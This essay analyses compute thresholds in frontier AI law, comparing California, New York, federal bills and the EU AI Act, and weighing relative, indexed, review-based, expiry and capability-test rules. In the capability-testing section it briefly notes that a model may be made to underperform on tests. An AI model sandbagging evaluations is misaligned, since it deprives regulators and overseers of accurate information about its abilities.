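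By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must still assess whether the definitions of a frontier model and its developers need updating, and report to the Legislature. It must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and how easily a developer can tell in advance whether the law applies. But the department can only recommend a new number, and the Legislature would have to pass another law to adopt it.

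New York took a different route to nearly the same result. Its RAISE Act, which legislators passed in June 2025, originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of more than $100 million in compute costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the effective date as 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the new revenue test identical to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the amended text, which has a section on rulemaking authority, but none of its ten section headings mentions a review of the definitions.

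Illinois has since enacted a third state law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Outside the United States, South Korea's rules under its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also use 10^26.

### The bills in Congress

Federal legislators have also used 10^26. A Senate bill from autumn 2025 would have covered any model above that figure. The energy secretary could have proposed a new definition, but only Congress could have approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

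The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, defines a frontier model in the same way. Its heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, those figures rise to more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A new under secretary of commerce would have to review these thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision.

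However, the under secretary could only raise the compute figure, and this limit fits poorly with the bill's criteria. Under those criteria, the under secretary is to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't, taking account of better algorithms. If better algorithms let a developer build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, meeting the criteria would require a lower threshold, which the under secretary couldn't set. This is a practical problem, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations.

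The July version would also have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Obernolte and Trahan were therefore ready to override the state laws while keeping the number that at least two of those laws used.

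Three bills were under discussion by early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and three House members' draft SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them but gives no compute threshold for any. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes" and gives no number either. The bills may still have thresholds, because short summaries often omit definitions. Among the 2026 bills, only the July version of the FRONTIER Act clearly has one.

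According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would also let a federal agency require companies to stay within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the "inputs" to development. Compute is an obvious input, but a limit on it would restrict what a company may do, whereas the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds determine which models the rules cover.

#### Anthropic and the EU's figure

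The EU's number has also appeared in the American debate. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the technology investor David Sacks complained that the bill treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Anthropic has said it favours the same figure as a starting point.

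Anthropic had its own reason for choosing 10^25, since it knew that many leading models were below 10^26. Someone who wants a lower round number will arrive at 10^25 whether or not the EU uses it, so the choice doesn't show that the EU threshold is spreading. A lower number also doesn't make a law stricter. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

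### Did lawmakers copy the number or choose it?

The wording is the best evidence of copying. SB 1047, SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the July FRONTIER Act all use the phrase from Executive Order 14110, "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Drafters working independently might have chosen the same power of ten, but they are unlikely to have all described it in the same twelve words.

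New York copied more than the definition. Its legislative findings include a sentence on the need for developers to take due care that nearly matches one in SB 53, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York changed "but collective safety" to "and collective safety" in the opening of that sentence.

The copying in New York was deliberate, though. Hochul made the amendments a condition of her signature, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the result closely tracks California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that legislators kept several important provisions of their own, so they evidently considered which parts to align. Matching definitions are useful in themselves, because a company can use one count to check whether both laws apply.

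There is much less evidence that anyone reassessed the number. A statement in favour of SB 53, quoted in a 2025 California Legislature analysis of an earlier version, justified 10^26 on the grounds that the companies above it spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training the most advanced models. This explains why the figure should be high, but not why it should be 10^26 rather than 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26.

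Lawmakers argued about the financial tests instead. Everything in this table uses 10^26 operations:

| Order, law or bill | What happened to it | Financial test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | None |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | Over $100 million to train the model |
| RAISE Act, original version | Signed in December 2025, then replaced | Over $100 million in compute costs |
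| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, amended version | In force from January 2027 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Introduced, then revised by Trahan | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, for large developers |

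Lobbyists and legislators presumably understood what a revenue limit would mean for particular companies, and fought over it. It is harder to form an opinion about an exponent, and there was less reason to fight over the compute figure once the revenue test protected smaller companies. Keeping 10^26 may therefore have been a sensible way to save effort, but it means that repeated use of the figure is weak evidence that it is right, since all six uses derive from one executive order and are far from independent.

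California's legislators recognised the limits of their approach. They wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require more legislation. Newsom had made much the same objection to SB 1047.

The American figure of 10^26 began as a stopgap in an executive order that has since been revoked. Like the name of a historical period, it is now used partly because others use it. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicted that many states would adopt the existing frameworks wholesale. California's department must consider federal thresholds when it reviews its own, and federal drafters have borrowed from the states, so each could end up keeping 10^26 because the other does.

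This may eventually put pressure on the EU as well. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, global companies would face the same headline figure in the EU, California and New York. That would be convenient for them, but it has no bearing on which models are dangerous or advanced. The convenience would also be limited, because the EU has its own rules about what to count, such as the compute used to generate synthetic data.

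### Do developers stay below the line?

The public data cannot show whether developers are already keeping models just below 10^25 or 10^26. Economists could detect French companies bunching at 49 employees because they had exact headcounts for many companies. Only a few dozen AI models are relevant, and outsiders have to estimate the compute of most of them.

Epoch AI's estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With that much error, a French company with 49 employees could be recorded as having anywhere from 22 to 108, and the pile-up at 49 would not show. Models just below the threshold are also less likely to be listed, since most people who keep such lists are interested in the models above it.

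Even perfect compute figures would not be enough to tell deliberate avoidance of the threshold from chance. Suppose 20 models would normally fall between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, half on each side of the threshold. If two developers each shrank a training run to avoid the stricter duties, 12 models would fall below the threshold and 8 above. But chance alone would put at least 12 of the 20 below it about a quarter of the time.

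Individual cases are no more conclusive. Mistral had an obvious reason to stay below 10^25, but Epoch estimates that two of its models exceeded that threshold. If the estimates are right, the threshold didn't constrain Mistral. But both models came out in 2024, about a year or more before the duties applied, so the company had little to avoid yet.

Anthropic does not appear to have kept models below 10^26 to avoid the American threshold. It published the information voluntarily and asked for American rules to start at 10^25, and a company trying to benefit from a threshold of 10^26 would have little reason to do either. Anthropic attributes its low totals to better algorithms, though a company avoiding regulation would probably claim the same.

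The two laws also create different incentives to stay below their thresholds. Under SB 53, a company that has trained one model above 10^26 is already a frontier developer. If its revenue is above $500 million, it needs a safety framework whatever the size of its next model. Keeping that model below the threshold avoids only the duties specific to that model. In the EU, the stricter duties attach to each model, so a company that keeps all its models below 10^25 can avoid them entirely unless the Commission designates one. Any avoidance is therefore more likely around the EU threshold, particularly among developers with only one or two large models.

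The AI Office can look for it more easily than outsiders can. Notifications cover only models above the threshold, but providers of other general-purpose models must record their training compute and give it to the office on request, unless they have an open-source exemption. Officials could compare the number of models just below 10^25 with the number just below a figure that has no legal effect, such as 3 × 10^24. They could also ask companies how much compute they had planned for each model before training began. A run that a company planned at 1.3 × 10^25 and stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 would be much better evidence than the final total alone, though the company might have stopped because it ran out of useful data.

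## Which revision rules would keep the threshold tied to its purpose?

A revision rule determines who changes a legal number, when and by how much. The AI Act gives the Commission this power but leaves the timing and size of changes largely open. The Commission must act "when necessary" and may choose any new compute threshold that reflects the state of the art. Researchers have proposed ways to determine the timing and size, ranging from automatic formulas to expert bodies with full discretion.

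No single threshold can track both the leading models and a fixed level of ability. Most proposals aim to track the leading models, as the Commission does in its reading of the Act.

### A fixed distance below the largest run

A relative threshold moves with the largest training run. Erben and colleagues give the example of a line one order of magnitude below it:

threshold = largest known training run / 10

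The largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. The threshold would be a tenth of that, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A model would leave the stricter tier when somebody trained another with more than ten times its compute. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a model that starts as the largest would leave the tier after about seventeen months.

A threshold set relative to the largest training run would give the regulator a more stable workload than a fixed one. Epoch AI found that the number of notable new models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run has grown by only about 11% a year since 2010. The number above any fixed threshold grows much faster.

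The weakness is that one company's decision can change the threshold for everybody. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Suppose xAI then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP that was again no better than its rivals. The threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and Claude Opus 4, which Epoch puts at 1.5 × 10^26, would leave the tier even though frontier capabilities had not changed.

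Companies could also move a relative threshold by choosing which training runs to disclose, as Erben and colleagues warn. A developer with one enormous model and several smaller ones could publicise its largest run to raise the threshold and exempt the smaller models from the stricter duties. Another might conceal its largest run to keep the threshold low, so that smaller competitors stayed covered. The largest publicly known run has barely grown since early 2025. Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP then, and Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's slightly larger run as the record in the second half of 2026. The largest runs may have stopped growing, or companies may have stopped disclosing them, but a relative threshold would have barely moved in either case.

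Both problems have decent remedies. The AI Office could use the totals that providers must report to it, since a company that misreports risks a fine. It could also average over several developers. Epoch's highest numerical estimates for five of them are 5 × 10^26 for xAI, 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic, 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI, 5.2 × 10^25 for Meta and 5.0 × 10^25 for Google. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is about 1.0 × 10^26. A tenth of that is 1.0 × 10^25, which happens to be the current threshold.

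That coincidence is not very reassuring, because the Google figure is for a 2023 model and Meta's is a preliminary figure for a model still in training. Epoch has no numerical estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the average is much harder to manipulate than the largest run. If xAI quadrupled its largest run, a threshold tied to that run alone would quadruple, while one tied to the average would rise by about 32%.

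Planning is a harder problem, because a rival's announcement could change the threshold partway through a training run, which Erben and colleagues say typically lasts two to six months. A rise would do little harm, since the developer would have fewer duties than it had planned for. A fall, perhaps after a company corrected an exaggerated figure, could impose duties on a developer with no safety team. The rule could avoid this by applying the threshold in force when the main training run began.

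### How many models would each rule catch?

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, an April 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning compared fixed and relative thresholds. They projected how much compute developers would devote to training each year, divided it among models of different sizes in line with recent patterns, and counted the models above each threshold. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, giving each range a 90% chance of containing the true number. They expected each year to add more models than the year before.

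Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run, would capture 14 to 16 new models every year from 2025 to 2028. For a regulator with a fixed number of staff, this steady number is the strongest argument for a relative rule.

The forecast fits the first few months reasonably well. About a dozen of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list appeared in the first half of 2025. If developers kept adding 24 a year, the total would reach about 117 by the end of 2028. That is near the bottom of the forecast range, and reaching the middle would require the acceleration that Kumar and Manning predicted. Five of the new models had compute estimates within a factor of ten of Grok-3, and another five had no estimate but may belong there too. This implies 10 to 20 such models a year, and the forecast of 14 to 16 is in the middle of that range.

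The projections for 10^26 FLOP seem less reliable. Epoch's separate median projection was about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, but Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less compute. Developers could still easily reach 45 models by 2028. To reach 148, most developers would have to use much more compute per model than Anthropic, one of the most successful companies in the field, apparently needs.

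Nobody has published a comparable count since mid-2025, so all of this is provisional. Forecasts of model numbers are also very uncertain. For dates between August 2025 and August 2026, Erben and colleagues' projection of models above 10^25 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

### Following a published trend

Indexation would raise the threshold by a formula, whatever any single company did:

threshold = 10^25 × g^t

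Here g is the yearly growth factor of the largest training runs and t is the number of years since the starting date. Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the overall growth trend, as a more robust alternative to the largest run. The best feature of this approach is that a company planning a model for 2029 could calculate the threshold today, and no competitor's announcement would change it.

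Errors in the growth rate compound, though. Epoch AI estimates that growth has been about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. After one year, the thresholds from the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 1.5, which is tolerable. After three years, they are 6.4 × 10^26 and 2.2 × 10^27, and after five years they differ by a factor of 7.6.

The formula would also stay the same if the trend in training compute changed. Other laws index their numbers to population or the size of the economy, which change slowly and are measured well by statistical offices. Training compute grows quickly, and the published trend is based on a private organisation's estimates of figures that most companies keep secret.

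Setting the limit in euros would index the threshold more gently. If a euro bought 40% more computation each year, a fixed training budget would buy 2.7 times as much after three years, so the threshold in FLOP would rise without anyone amending it. But it would rise only as chip prices fell, not as companies chose to spend more, so the largest runs would probably still outgrow it. Two companies could also pay very different prices for identical runs, particularly if one of them made its own chips.

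### Three rules, nine models

The next table applies a fixed, a relative and an indexed threshold to the same nine models, using Epoch's figures. The indexed threshold appears twice because indexing could start from the political agreement of December 2023 or from the Act's entry into force in August 2024. Both versions assume fivefold yearly growth up to early December 2026.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Fixed: 10^25 | Relative: 5 × 10^25 | Indexed from December 2023: 1.25 × 10^27 | Indexed from August 2024: 4.4 × 10^26 |
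|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes | On the line | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | No |
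| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | No | No | No |

The fixed threshold covers eight of the nine models, including Huawei's Pangu Ultra, which is barely above it. The relative threshold covers four, and possibly a fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, whose compute estimate Epoch calls speculative.

If the threshold had been indexed from December 2023, no model with a public compute estimate would now be in the stricter tier. The threshold would be below Grok 4's training compute only if the annual growth factor, g, were under about 3.7, and Epoch's plausible range starts at four. Starting eight months later would cut the threshold to roughly a third and bring in the two Grok models, though neither date is obviously the right one.

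All nine models are more than a year old. For the 2026 Claude models, we have only Anthropic's statement that most took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The fixed threshold probably covers many of them, the relative one covers any above 5 × 10^25, and both indexed versions exclude all those below 10^26. A 2026 Claude model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below the relative threshold, while GPT-4.5, an older and probably much weaker model, would still be covered.

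Politicians don't agree on where the frontier is either. David Sacks, a former adviser on AI to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 is far too low for a safety law. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times that threshold. This is close to what the trend implies, but it is twice the largest training run Epoch has recorded and more than ten times the compute used for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A threshold set at a tenth of the frontier could therefore be 10^26, 5 × 10^25 or less than 10^25, depending on which figure the regulator accepted.

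### Reviews on fixed dates

A review lets people weigh evidence that a formula leaves out. In the executive summary of their study, Erben and colleagues recommend two reviews a year, run by the enforcement authority with help from technical experts. The reviewers would look at how many models the threshold catches, how much recent models have improved, and whether algorithms have become more efficient. In 2026, they could have left the threshold unchanged after noticing that some leading models needed surprisingly little compute.

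Training compute roughly doubles every six months, so each review has to look ahead. Erben and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that suits the end of the period it covers. They also want regulators to publish non-binding projected ranges for later thresholds to help companies plan. Except in an emergency, the rules for a training run shouldn't change while it is under way.

Developers can also plan around a known review date. A company might finish a model just before an expected reduction in the threshold, or delay one until after an expected rise. It could also hold back figures until a review was over. If a breakthrough came in the week after a review, the threshold would not be adjusted for nearly six months unless the rules allowed an extra review.

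Two revisions a year would strain the EU's procedure. A new threshold ordinarily takes about 23 weeks to come into force after the draft is published, so the next draft would be due three weeks later. It makes more sense to review the threshold often but rarely change it. The Commission could, for example, check the number of covered models every six months and change the threshold only when that number left an agreed band.

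Erben and colleagues' figure of the 10 to 20 most advanced models would be a natural band for the threshold to cover. Among the models on Epoch's mid-2025 list with numerical estimates, plus Grok 4, a threshold just above 2.1 × 10^25 would have kept the top fifteen. GPT-4 Turbo would have been fifteenth at 2.2 × 10^25, and GPT-4 would have fallen just outside at 2.1 × 10^25. Those two estimates differ by about 5%, far less than the uncertainty in such estimates, so officials could not reliably target exactly fifteen models and the band should be wide.

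The AI Office seems to have enough staff for these reviews, particularly if a better threshold then reduced its work on old models. Stan reported that the unit evaluating these models had 36 staff when enforcement began. If four of them spent two months on each review, two reviews a year would take 16 of the unit's 432 person-months, or just under 4%. But those four would probably be among the few who could also evaluate a dangerous new model, and in a busy month the review would be easier to postpone.

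### A body that never stops looking

Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year in their executive summary, but they "gravitate towards" continuous assessment in the study's fuller discussion. A dedicated body would track training compute and capabilities all year and propose a new threshold whenever the evidence called for one. The two recommendations are compatible, since the summary also recommends that experts monitor developments between reviews and be able to call an extra one.

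The main argument for a permanent body is expertise. A committee that meets twice a year has to relearn the subject each time and may miss trends that develop between meetings. Permanent staff get to know the companies' methods and can exchange information with regulators abroad. They could also commission research that companies have little reason to publish. Erben and colleagues raise the possibility of ablation studies, in which researchers remove one improvement from a training method to measure how much it contributed. This would give regulators better evidence on algorithmic efficiency, though experiments at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive.

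This flexibility would create uncertainty for companies, because the threshold could change at any time. Erben and colleagues mention a minimum period between changes, with an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs. They also worry that a provider could influence the assessors by disclosing results selectively, perhaps for models it never meant to release. Their proposed check on reported compute would help with this by flagging models that perform unusually well for their declared totals for closer review.

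On paper, the EU already has something close to continuous assessment. The Commission can act whenever a change becomes necessary, and a scientific panel advises it. But the Commission has no public timetable and no duty to explain a decision to leave the number alone. Continuous assessment gives it better evidence but no deadline, so it can always put off a decision, and uncertainty about AI will always provide a respectable reason. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the dilemma policymakers face. If they respond too early, they may entrench ineffective rules, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious risks.

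### An expiry date

With an expiry date, the threshold would lapse on a set date unless the authorities renewed or replaced it, so they could no longer keep it by doing nothing.

Some EU competition rules already work this way. One Commission regulation automatically exempts many agreements between suppliers and distributors from the ban on restricting competition, if neither side has more than 30% of its market. The 2010 version expired on 31 May 2022. The Commission evaluated it, consulted companies and adopted a successor that runs until 31 May 2034, keeping the limit at 30%. Because the regulation was due to expire, the Commission had to decide what to do and give its reasons, but it didn't have to change the number. That is roughly what a revision rule should do when a number might still be right.

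Twelve years would be far too long for a compute threshold to last without renewal. Two years might suit, since it would take most of a year to study, draft and scrutinise a renewal.

An expiry date is difficult to design because the law must say what happens if nobody agrees on a renewal in time. If the presumption disappeared, providers would no longer enter the stricter tier automatically, so companies that wanted fewer duties would have a reason to obstruct renewal. If the threshold reverted to 10^25, supporters of that number would gain from delay. A fallback that nobody likes is probably best. For example, a threshold that dropped to 5 × 10^24 on expiry would give both the companies and an overworked AI Office a reason to agree. It would also burden small developers because of a dispute in Brussels, so the law would need to give them a long notice period.

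### Testing what models can do

Of these options, only capability tests could serve the other purpose, catching every model with a given ability. A fixed score on a well-designed test keeps roughly the same meaning over time, whereas a fixed number of FLOPs produces a more capable model each year. If the concern is help with biological weapons, testing for that makes more sense than measuring training compute.

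However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months, when the best models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. The paper's method partly solves this problem by comparing results where tests overlap to place models and tests on one scale. A regulator could then replace an old test with a harder one without starting again. The method makes no assumption about how ability depends on training compute.

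Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, on which the original GPT-4 scores about 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, about 162. Suppose the law covered every model within ten points of the best. With Fable 5 in the lead, the line would be at 152.5. Gemini 3 Pro, the record holder of November 2025, scores 153.1 and would narrowly qualify. But Epoch's range for that score runs from 151.3 to 155.1, so a slightly different choice of tests could change its classification. The record rose 9.4 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5, in less than seven months. At that pace, a new leader would drop out of the tier after about seven months, sooner than under the relative compute threshold.

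The stronger objection to testing is that the Act's duties are supposed to start during training, before there is a finished model to test. Early versions can be tested partway through a run, but the last stages of training may add the ability that matters. A developer may also get a low score by making the model underperform on the test.

Pre-training loss would be available sooner. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan welcomed the idea and agrees that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pre-training loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a legal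 threshold based on it alone would miss much of the recent progress.

Most researchers who have looked at this want to use tests alongside compute, not in its place. Heim and Koessler recommend updating compute thresholds and complementing them with other metrics. Ansari describes a more ambitious proposal by Watson for a weighted framework covering several sources of capability. A weighted score could be more accurate, but companies would dispute the weights. A simpler rule would use compute to decide early which models are covered, then use test results to exempt models that turn out weak and add strong ones that used little compute.

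### Thresholds on the company

The law's duties could also depend on who made the model. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener presented California's SB 53 as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. SB 53 uses annual revenue as a criterion for its heavier duties, and a July 2026 bill in Congress used spending on AI as well.

This approach handles algorithmic efficiency better than any compute figure. A company that spends billions on research would still be covered if it trained an excellent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The approach also addresses Sacks's complaint that the fixed costs of a safety law are relatively heavier for small developers. The necessary figures appear in audited accounts, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate them from chip-hours.

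But a company's size doesn't track the danger of its models closely enough. If a startup cheaply copied a leading model's abilities and released the result for anyone to download, a revenue test wouldn't cover it. Aramco, one of the richest companies in the world, would be covered by any such test, although its only model on Epoch's list used just over 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Spending on AI is therefore a better measure than revenue, but companies can divide their spending among subsidiaries and partners, and many will argue about what counts as AI.

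A test of company size therefore works best combined with some evidence about the models. It could exempt small companies whose models are slightly above a compute threshold, or extend basic reporting to any company with a very large research budget, whatever the size of its latest training run. Such reporting would give regulators advance notice of new models, which a threshold on individual models can no longer do reliably.

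### What the Commission could adopt by itself

The Commission's power under Article 51(3) covers more of these options than it might seem, though nobody has tested its limits in court.

| Option | Under the existing power | What would need new legislation |
|---|---|---|
| A different fixed number | Yes | Nothing |
| A relative or indexed threshold | Officials could use the formula as a guide, then adopt each result | Probably a formula that changes the legal number automatically |
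| Regular reviews | Yes, as a voluntary commitment | A binding duty to review on set dates |
| Continuous assessment | Yes, with the AI Office and the scientific panel as advisers | Giving an outside body the power to set the number |
| An expiry date | Possibly, for a new number that the Commission adopts | Making the presumption itself lapse |
| Capability tests | Yes, as an additional indicator | Probably abolishing the compute presumption |
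| Company size or spending | As background when setting enforcement priorities | A general exemption or trigger based on size |

An automatic formula is the most legally doubtful option, because Parliament and the Council have the right to object to each change, and a formula could change the threshold without giving them another chance to do so. The Commission might argue that "threshold" can mean a calculated value as well as a fixed one. If the formula relied on a private organisation's estimates, that organisation would in effect help to write EU law. The Digital Services Act avoids bypassing Parliament and the Council because legislators put the population formula in the law itself, and the Commission still adopts each adjustment as a delegated act.

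A schedule would be safer. One delegated act could set the threshold at, say, 2 × 10^25 from July 2027 and 4 × 10^25 from July 2028, with a review before the second step. Companies could plan for both numbers, and Parliament and the Council could reject the whole schedule at the start. The Commission would still have to guess at growth, but it could amend the second step if the guess looked wrong.

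Capability tests are a more promising use of the Commission's existing power than the debate suggests. The Commission could start from the proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities in the same collection as Erben and colleagues' work. A test score wouldn't have the legal force of the compute presumption unless the Commission created a second presumption, and it is unclear whether it lawfully could. A score could still be evidence for putting a capable model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP into the stricter tier.

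The voluntary options are the quickest to adopt. The Commission could announce two reviews a year, publish how many models its threshold covers without naming them, and explain each time why it changed or kept the number. A later Commission could drop the practice just as easily unless the Act were amended to require it.
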